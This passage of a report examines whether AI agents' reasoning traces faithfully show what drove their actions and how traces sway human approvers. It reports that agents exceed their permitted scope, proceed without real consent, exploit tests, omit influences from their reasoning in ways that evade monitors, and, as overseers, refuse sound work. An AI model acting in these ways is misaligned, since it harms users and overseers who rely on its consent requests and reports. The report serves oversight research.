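Finally, wrong answers were common in all of these experiments. If only 1% of requests are faulty, the "high confidence" label from the worked example should raise an approver's belief that a request is sound from 99% to 99.2%, and a missing label should lower it only to 97%. An approver who investigates requests without the label would then find a fault in only about 1 of every 34, and may well stop investigating. No participant judged more than about 60 cases, so these experiments can't show how soon that would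 happen.

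## Whether a reasoning trace shows what drove the action

An operator can check a confidence score against outcomes, but a reasoning trace is harder to check because nobody can directly observe the computation behind it. Indirect tests show that traces often leave out something that changed the model's answer. How often this happens varies a lot with the model, the kind of influence and the scoring method.

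### Where a trace and an action can come apart

The model's written reasoning may not match its computation. Suppose the agent in the table case had read an old ticket in which a senior engineer called the table obsolete, and would not have proposed the deletion without the ticket. If the trace mentions only the 90 days without a read, an approver can confirm that claim and never learn that the proposal depends on the ticket.

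The summary the approver sees may not match the written reasoning. The agent might have noted that 90 days could be too short because some jobs run quarterly, and then recommended the deletion anyway. If the summary included the 90 days but not this doubt, the approver would miss the one remark that pointed towards the billing job.

The action may not match the stated plan. An agent could say in its request that it will archive a table before deleting it, then delete the table without archiving it. The approver would have consented to a safer action than the one the agent took.

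A trace can avoid all three gaps and still support a bad decision. In the original table case, the agent may have proposed the deletion because nothing had read the table for 90 days, told the approver so, and done exactly what it proposed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates faithfulness, whether a trace reflects the information the model relied on, from validity, whether the reasoning is good. That agent's trace would be faithful, but a table can go unread for 90 days and still be needed.

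*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness further. It treats the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A as a chain, in which the relevant information should pass from P through C to A. A trace is sufficient if it contains the information that supports the answer, and necessary if the model actually uses it to produce the answer. It is complete if the prompt reveals little more about the answer to someone who already has the trace:

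I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A trace can have one of these properties without the others. In the old ticket example, the trace about the 90 days might be necessary, because the agent would not have proposed the deletion without it, but incomplete, because the ticket also influenced the proposal.

### Planting a hint

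One common test comes from Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically changed models' answers to a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention the features.

Chen and colleagues applied the idea in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint and measured how often a model mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Models that learned to exploit hints more through training by trial and reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Traces that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length did not show that it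 was complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, and an answer presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. Young also scored the traces by searching for keywords and sending unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

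| Model | Hint acknowledged, according to keywords and panel | Hint acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
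| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

These rates are mostly much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but they depend heavily on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under one scoring method and seventh under the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% here, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These percentages therefore shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of a model. Both studies found that DeepSeek-R1 often leaves out an influence that changed its answer. The number of parameters a model used was a poor predictor of how often it acknowledged hints.

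How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. According to Claude Sonnet 4, they acknowledged the answer key from unauthorised access 79% of the time, the professor's opinion 54% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer 36% of the time. This is discouraging for escalation requests, because an agent at work seldom meets a stolen answer key but often reads colleagues' opinions and notes from its own earlier sessions. However, these studies used exam questions, and none measured how often agents acknowledge such influences when they propose an action.

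### Removing or corrupting steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether models use the reasoning they write down, which a hint test can't show. They cut traces short, reworded them, replaced them with rows of dots, or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed.

One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% in the model's reasoning trace to 20%, and the model then calculated 6%. Since 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67% instead of the correct answer. In this case, the model was clearly using its written reasoning.

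The model's answer often didn't depend on its reasoning trace. Having the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and a third set at elementary level, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Without any written reasoning, the model could correctly answer 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems. On most tasks, larger models' traces were less faithful than smaller models' traces, perhaps because larger models could do more without writing anything down.

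Models given dots in place of a reasoning trace were no more accurate than models with no trace, and rewording the trace made little difference. This suggests that the benefit of written reasoning came from its content rather than from extra computing time or a code hidden in the choice of words. But these were 2023 models, whose traces averaged four sentences.

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that forms part of the model's computation from reasoning that mainly rationalises a conclusion afterwards. An approver can't tell from the text alone which kind a request contains.

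### When a trace constrains the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined how a trace's influence on the answer depends on task difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The trace had constrained the answer if the model followed the error to a wrong one, and was largely decorative if the model ignored it. The model could also notice and correct the error.

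The table shows how often each model followed the error, with its ordinary accuracy on the same tasks in brackets.

| Tasks | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

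For Gemma and Llama, the trace mattered more on tasks the model found harder. The errors inserted in the mathematics questions were mostly of a different kind from those in the other questions, so Jia and Mu also compared similar tasks. When they changed numbers in the trace, Gemma followed the error 3.9% of the time on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder multistep arithmetic. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

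The comparison holds better within a model than between models. School mathematics was harder for Llama than MMLU was for Gemma, yet Llama followed errors less often. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, rarely followed errors. Jia and Mu suggest that such training makes models more likely to check their own work.

The exact rates for BIG-Bench Hard are also doubtful. People who classified a random sample of Gemma's continuations judged that it had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automated labels. The order of the three task sets was the same with both sets of labels. All three models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest current models may behave differently.

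Following an error in its trace doesn't always show that a model needed to reason in writing. Questions about global facts mainly test memory, so Gemma may have accepted a false statement on them because it was unsure of the fact. The test also checks only whether the trace affects the answer, not whether the trace matches the computation that produced it.

If the pattern holds for agents, traces are probably least informative about simple requests. A capable model can conclude from one log query that a table looks unused, and might propose deleting it regardless of what it wrote in the trace. When a model writes a long plan for moving a database, the written steps are more likely to determine the result, so an approver who finds an error in an early step has good reason to doubt everything after it.

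### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model performs many operations at once, so any readable account has to leave some out. A trace that omits a hint might still accurately report other reasoning the model used.

They first reproduced the pessimistic result with three small models. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then tested the same traces in other ways. Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. They also made a model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one model, at least half of the traces this method could assess contained a step that affected the answer.

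A hint that the trace doesn't mention can also affect the action by shaping the reasoning the trace records. The ticket calling the table obsolete might lead the agent to look only for signs of disuse, and the trace would then show that one-sided search. Both the ticket and the search would be real causes of the proposal. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this kind of influence in their experiments.

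They also sampled many traces for each question. If each trace mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of k traces does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 traces, which Zaman and Srivastava take as a sign that single traces were incomplete. The other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra traces barely helped when the hints were in the question's metadata or in visual marks beside the answers.

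This is a fair correction to the claim that traces are mere decoration, but it is of little help to an approver, who reads only one trace. If every question had the same p, a p of only 13% would give a 0.9 chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions the professor, yet any single trace would leave the professor out 87% of the time. It makes no difference to someone deciding whether to delete a table if a researcher calls that omission unfaithful or incomplete.

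### From the trace to the summary

Most of these tests examine the full trace, but approvers often see something much shorter. In the format described earlier, Sato allows the agent 1,000 characters (roughly 250 tokens) to explain itself. The models in Young's study had median traces of 827 to 3,818 tokens on multiple-choice questions, so a trace of even the shortest median length would have to be cut by about 70% to fit.

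*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured what models include in their reasoning but leave out of their visible answers. It used the same models and hints, and searched both texts for keywords related to the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A reader who saw only the visible answer would thus have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases, although it usually appeared in the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which did best in Young's other test as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 92.5% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B was much more open and did this in 19.6% of cases. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword. A model with an informative trace may therefore still give the user an uninformative explanation.

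Keyword searches miss paraphrases, and a long trace is more likely than a short answer to include a word such as "source" or "pattern" for an unrelated reason. The prompt also told the models to select exactly one answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint. An agent that has to justify an action might say more about what influenced it.

Commercial providers often return a summary instead of the full trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that a cheaper, less capable model typically writes the summary. It also reports that summaries for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the full reasoning, and that one covered only the closing remarks about formatting the answer.

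In the table case, a summariser that has to cut four fifths of the text would probably keep the conclusion and its main support. It could easily cut the agent's passing doubt about quarterly jobs, which is what an approver most needs to see. A request could at least indicate whether its "reason" field contains the original trace, the agent's own explanation or another model's summary.

### From the plan to the action

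A model can also reason sensibly and then act against its reasoning. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that safe behaviour in text doesn't reliably carry over to agents' tool calls. The paper includes a measure for cases where a model's trace explicitly mentions a risk and the model makes the forbidden call anyway. The measure matches phrases, so it would miss risks described in unexpected words.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of runs AISI examined in which the model was especially likely to exceed its permitted scope. In all of these runs, the model considered the scope in its reasoning, but it often went on to violate it. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%),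 but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

An approver who read such a trace would see an agent that understood its limits and was asking for consent, and might reasonably expect it to wait for an answer. The model also often considered that the environment might be simulated. AISI doesn't know how much this affected its actions, so the rates may not apply to real work.

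Serious departures from what users wanted seem to be rare in more ordinary tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, the user had asked for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing tests and merge the changes under certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions.

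Software can narrow this gap more easily than the others because a runtime can record both the approved command and the executed one. In the table case, the runtime could refuse to delete the table until the archive exists. Nobody has a similar record of the model's computation to compare with its reasoning trace.

### Traces as a safety signal

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should preserve readable traces despite these faults. The paper has more than 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It focuses mainly on monitorability, or how well a reader, usually an automated system, can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought. A trace can be useful for this without reporting everything that influenced the model.

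Korbak and colleagues base part of their argument on how current models work. Most large models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To build on a result from a late layer, the model has to write it out as a token and read it back in. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so on tasks the model could manage without writing.

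A reasoning trace offers better protection when the model has to write out its reasoning to complete the task, because it can't leave out steps it needs. However, this guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace. The part that would reveal a problem could still stay in the model's internal computation, and people might not understand everything they read. Some harmful actions, such as deleting a table with a single command, also need little reasoning.

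In practice, traces have exposed quite a lot of misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues describe models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and one that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An approver who saw the second remark beside a payment request would have a strong reason to refuse.

Traces may not remain this useful. If developers reward traces for looking good, models may learn to write acceptable reasoning instead of the reasoning they use. Training on results alone could make traces drift away from readable language, and new kinds of model may reason without writing anything down. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another risk and cites recent concern about traces accidentally being included in the grading of models.

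*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that developers track whether a person can follow a trace and whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The paper advises against training models on these measures, because a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

### GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

The latest measurements suggest that monitorability has begun to decline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. It also says Astra is better aligned, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in the replayed coding tasks. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

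In the system card's detailed tests, Astra performed tasks and a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done. Some questions were about whether a planted hint or other deliberate change had affected the result. Others were about which steps Astra had taken, or whether its output had some property, such as cheating on a coding task. OpenAI scored the monitor using g-mean², the share of positive cases it caught multiplied by the share of negative cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

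Given only the reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Much of the overall gap arose because Astra's traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

The gap did not close in a test of destructive actions or in one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both tests, the change that OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". In the table case, an agent would be doing the same if it leaned towards deletion because of the old ticket but wrote only about the query log. In some coding tasks, Astra also tended to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rules.

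Astra's reasoning scored lower even when nobody had told the model to evade monitoring, so the decline matters for ordinary requests too. The safety overview says its findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI did give that instruction, and this is true of some of the most worrying results.

Astra can also control the form of its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their traces, such as avoiding certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied about 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about 16%, and GPT-5.5 less than 2%. OpenAI considers this control undesirable because a model could use it to shape its reasoning to suit a reader. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so difficult tasks may remain easier to monitor than simple ones.

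A monitor given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often cited the planted influence. In general, monitors still did substantially better in these tests when they had access to the reasoning.

### Monitors, investigators and approvers

Reasoning traces are much more useful to a monitor searching for signs of trouble than to an approver, who may read them as a reason to say yes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests result from instructions that an attacker planted in a document. The traces reveal this in 6 of those 10 requests, and 10 of the other 990 traces look equally suspicious.

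| | Requests | Caused by an attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious trace | 16 | 6 | 37.5% |
| Clean trace | 984 | 4 | 0.4% |
| All requests | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

A suspicious trace raises the chance of an attack from 1% to nearly 38%, which justifies an investigation, but a clean trace lowers it only to 0.4%. A clean trace also provides no evidence against an honest mistake, such as overlooking the billing job, because the agent would repeat the mistake in its trace.

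Monitors can also read every trace in full and compare it with the agent's actions. The monitor in OpenAI's tests was a leading model that reasoned at length before answering. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where the agent can easily try again. An approver who handles dozens of requests an hour can't check every trace this closely, and may have only the summary. Readers also have trouble noticing what a trace leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), people detected omissions in flawed reasoning 39% of the time and contradictions 69% of the time.

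An investigator already knows what went wrong, so after a failed billing run they could search the full trace for any mention of quarterly jobs. They could also run the agent several times in a copy of the database, with and without the old ticket, to see whether the ticket had changed the agent's proposal. That would amount to a hint test on the actual case, and it could reveal an influence that doesn't appear in the trace.

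Showing reasoning traces to more people might make the traces less useful to monitors. Korbak and colleagues point out that visible traces would let users report problems, but could also pressure developers to train models to write reasoning that looks safe. They don't recommend for or against showing traces. If developers also trained on approvals, the feedback loop described earlier would add to that pressure. A company that only rents access to a model may be unable to check whether this happens.

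## How reasoning traces change human decisions

A reasoning trace can help an approver find a mistake even if it is incomplete, and it can do harm even if it is faithful, when it only makes a bad request sound well considered. In several experiments, people who saw an AI system's reasons accepted more of its answers, including more of the wrong ones. Reasons reduced overreliance mainly when they made errors easy to see.

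### Checking a computer-using agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to an approver's situation. In three studies, people checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Its trace is broader than a chain of thought and contains the agent's plan, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

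In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list a website's tuna appetiser recipes, and work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The result was wrong for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but chose to trust it anyway.

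Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. But all of them had it, so the study can't show whether they would have missed more or fewer errors without it.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. The researchers made the summaries by hand, and participants could always consult the full trace beside the summary.

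| Summary | Contents | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Participants did worst on wrong answers when they saw the flowchart, the format that shows the process most prominently. However, each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 23 judgements, and each format came with different questions, which could explain the gap.

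Looking at the process also helped some participants. One knew what a proper check would involve and found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, as the task required.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant passages and screenshots in the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with Magentic-UI's original display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts in the first two rows below follow from the published percentages and average ratings.

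| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly only because participants accepted two more right answers. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but were more confident in those mistakes with the new display. Of the two main effects, the rise in misplaced confidence is slightly better supported. The 95% confidence interval for its effect size runs from 0.01 to 1.88, just excluding zero. The interval for the time saved in finding errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new display may not have saved any time. Both results are uncertain because the study had so few participants.

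Part of the extra confidence may have come from the checklist. If the agent's trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the interface put a green tick beside that requirement. Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to confirm, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss errors elsewhere.

These participants judged finished answers to questions, whereas an approver judges an action before it happens. Many participants could also redo the task themselves, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think may have reduced the difference between the two displays. An approver usually can't redo a week of an agent's database work, so they would depend more on the trace.

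### Which flaws readers notice

In a much larger experiment, Park and colleagues showed each of 800 people one picture with a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated how far they agreed with the verdict.

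| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Discrimination from sound reasoning (d′) | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | – | 4.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 1.4 | 3.4 |

People were about half as good at recognising a missing step as at recognising the other flaws, as measured by d′ values calculated here from the reported percentages. A reader can see a contradiction in the text and check an invented detail against the picture, but has to know what ought to be there to notice a missing step. The table case is of this harder kind because the agent's reason contains nothing false but leaves out the billing job.

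Participants who missed a flaw in the reasoning agreed with the verdict about as much (4.1) as people who had read sound reasoning, while those who noticed a flaw agreed less (3.3). Noticing the flaw may not have caused the lower agreement, because people who already disliked the verdict may have looked harder for errors.

Missing steps also seem to be the most common flaw in practice. The researchers collected reasoning from six models without planting any flaws and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of it, although the judge was GPT-5.2, one of the six. Automated checkers had similar trouble detecting omissions. A model told to look for errors in general caught 31% of the omissions. Telling it to look for missing premises raised this to 90%, but it then also flagged half of the sound reasoning.

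The experiment also varied the tone of the reasoning by swapping in words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants reported an error 50% of the time when the reasoning was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so they can't show by themselves whether confident wording made people worse at recognising flaws or just less inclined to report them.

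Every participant had to answer a direct question about errors, which probably made them read more critically than a busy approver would. They also had nothing outside the page to consult, whereas an approver with access to the database can sometimes find an omission by checking the facts, even one they would have missed in the text.

### Losing track of a long trace

The reasoning in that experiment was short, whereas *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan et al., 2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in a long trace and explain their difficulties. Several said the trace was too long and had no summary. Others couldn't connect conclusions to premises because the model had branched off, corrected itself or jumped ahead. To check a step, participants had to search the web or rely on what they already knew. They also started in different places. One judged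 the initial plan, another looked for key assumptions, and a third looked for passages where the model repeated itself.

In a trace about a baseball statistic, the model first recalled some figures with remarks such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps reused the figures as established facts, although the model had found no new evidence for them. Someone who read only the last part would have seen no sign of doubt. An approver who skims to the end of an agent's trace could likewise miss earlier doubts about a figure such as the 90 days.

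The researchers built a tool that marks suspicious steps and draws lines from each conclusion to its premises. They tested its error detection on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it caught 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty, so a reader would have to dismiss about two false warnings for every real one. Sixteen people rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. All of them used the tool, so their ratings don't show whether they found more errors than they would have in plain text. One participant said that working out the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning.

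### The dispute over explanations

Well before agents produced long reasoning traces, many experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in the experiments they reviewed was more accurate than the people it advised, so an explanation could have improved people's scores just by making them agree with the AI more often. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

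The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from preparation material for a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Some participants saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words for reviews and an argument of a sentence or two for law questions. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every option in the law questions, including the wrong ones.

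The AI's recommendation and confidence score helped people even without an explanation. On beer reviews, participants who saw both were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer left accuracy at 88%, and it brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and law questions, the explanation helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Showing an argument for a second answer when the AI was unsure made people agree with the AI less in those cases, but it didn't make their decisions more accurate overall.

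Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, an explanation of its answer raised people's accuracy by 5 percentage points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of those mistakes obvious and may have learned to rely on the AI less.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offered a different account of the disappointing results. They argued that in most experiments, checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, so people who want to save effort just accept the recommendation. If the task were much harder and the explanation no harder to check, people should use the explanation to catch errors.

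They tested this with mazes, which they could make harder without requiring special knowledge. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Half the participants saw only its suggestion, and half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in the small mazes (10 squares by 10) or the medium ones (25 by 25). In the large ones (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance, and accuracy rose. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes as well. In later experiments, explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more. A highlighted path is much easier to check than one written out as "left, up, right." People also accepted fewer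 wrong suggestions when correct answers paid more.

The two sets of results are compatible because the explanations were very different. A path through a wall proves the suggestion wrong to anyone who follows the line. The arguments for wrong answers to the law questions contained no such proof, because their author wrote them to sound plausible. An agent's reasons are usually more like those arguments, because an agent can't point out a fault it hasn't noticed.

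*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to factual questions. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could also reduce overreliance, because people who noticed them had a reason to doubt the answer.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, interpret these findings to mean that sources reduce the effort of verifying an answer, while an explanation may make the answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They note that people who received explanations rated the answers more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions.

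### When more detail makes an overseer stricter

A detailed trace does not necessarily make its reader more lenient. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how traces shift an overseer's threshold, but its overseers were five language models, so the results offer only an analogy to human approvers.

Each model reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to satisfy several criteria, such as price, food and service. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion, and the evidence always included a customer review that showed the fault. The researchers varied the accompanying trace, from none to a long account containing a false claim that the broken criterion had been rechecked. The table gives results for all five models when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. As before, a positive c means a strict overseer.

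| Trace | Sound recommendations approved | Faulty recommendations approved | Discrimination, d′ | Threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1% | 2.42 | 0.94 |
| Short summary | 50% | 1% | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| Detailed account | 40% | 0% | 2.66 | 1.59 |
| Detailed account with a false check | 40% | 0% | 2.68 | 1.58 |

The models caught nearly every fault with or without a trace, but they refused more sound recommendations as the trace became more detailed. This effect was strong in three models with publicly available weights and weak in two Claude models. The researchers estimated that the detailed trace would be worth having only if missing a fault were about 15 times as bad as refusing sound work.

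Much of the strictness came from claims that the models couldn't verify. In about 60% of the mistaken refusals, the model's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. When the researchers labelled the reviews with the restaurants' names, that reason disappeared and refusals fell sharply. Even with the labels, three of the models refused sound work more often when the trace was longer.

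The instructions told the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and to verify its claims before deciding. A person with forty requests waiting has less reason to test every claim, and may instead find a detailed account reassuring. The experiment also provides little evidence about hidden faults like the one in the billing job, because the evidence against each faulty recommendation was visible.

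### The cost-of-checking hypothesis

One hypothesis could reconcile most of these findings: a trace helps when it points to something the approver can check at low cost, and harms when it only persuades. It builds on Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument about effort, and a small extension of the earlier rule for when to check makes it more exact. Let b be how likely the approver thinks it is that the request is faulty, h the harm from approving a faulty request, t the cost of a check, and q the chance that the check would reveal a fault if there were one. From the approver's point of view, the check is worthwhile when

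b × q × h > t

A reasoning trace can make checking a request cheaper but also make it seem unnecessary. Suppose the approver thinks that 20% of requests are faulty, a mistake costs $100, and finding the evidence unaided takes $25 of their time. Even a perfect check (q = 1) would save only $20 on average, so the approver doesn't check. A trace that links directly to the evidence might cut the cost of checking to $5, which would make it worthwhile. But if reading the trace also leads the approver to believe that only 4% of such requests are faulty, the expected saving drops to $4, which is less than the cost, so they still don't check.

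The value of q matters because an easy check may be nearly useless. If the linked evidence would reveal only one fault in five, finding nothing wrong should lower the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 17%. An approver who thinks the check would have revealed any fault will instead feel certain there is none. This misplaced confidence could explain why participants in the third study of Magentic-UI found no more errors, even though the interface made it easier to look things up.

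| Source | Result | Fit with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | A highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes | Good, because it made errors much cheaper to see |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | The path made no difference in medium mazes | Doubtful, because it should have saved some effort |
| Bansal and colleagues | Arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy | Good, because they persuaded people without exposing the error |
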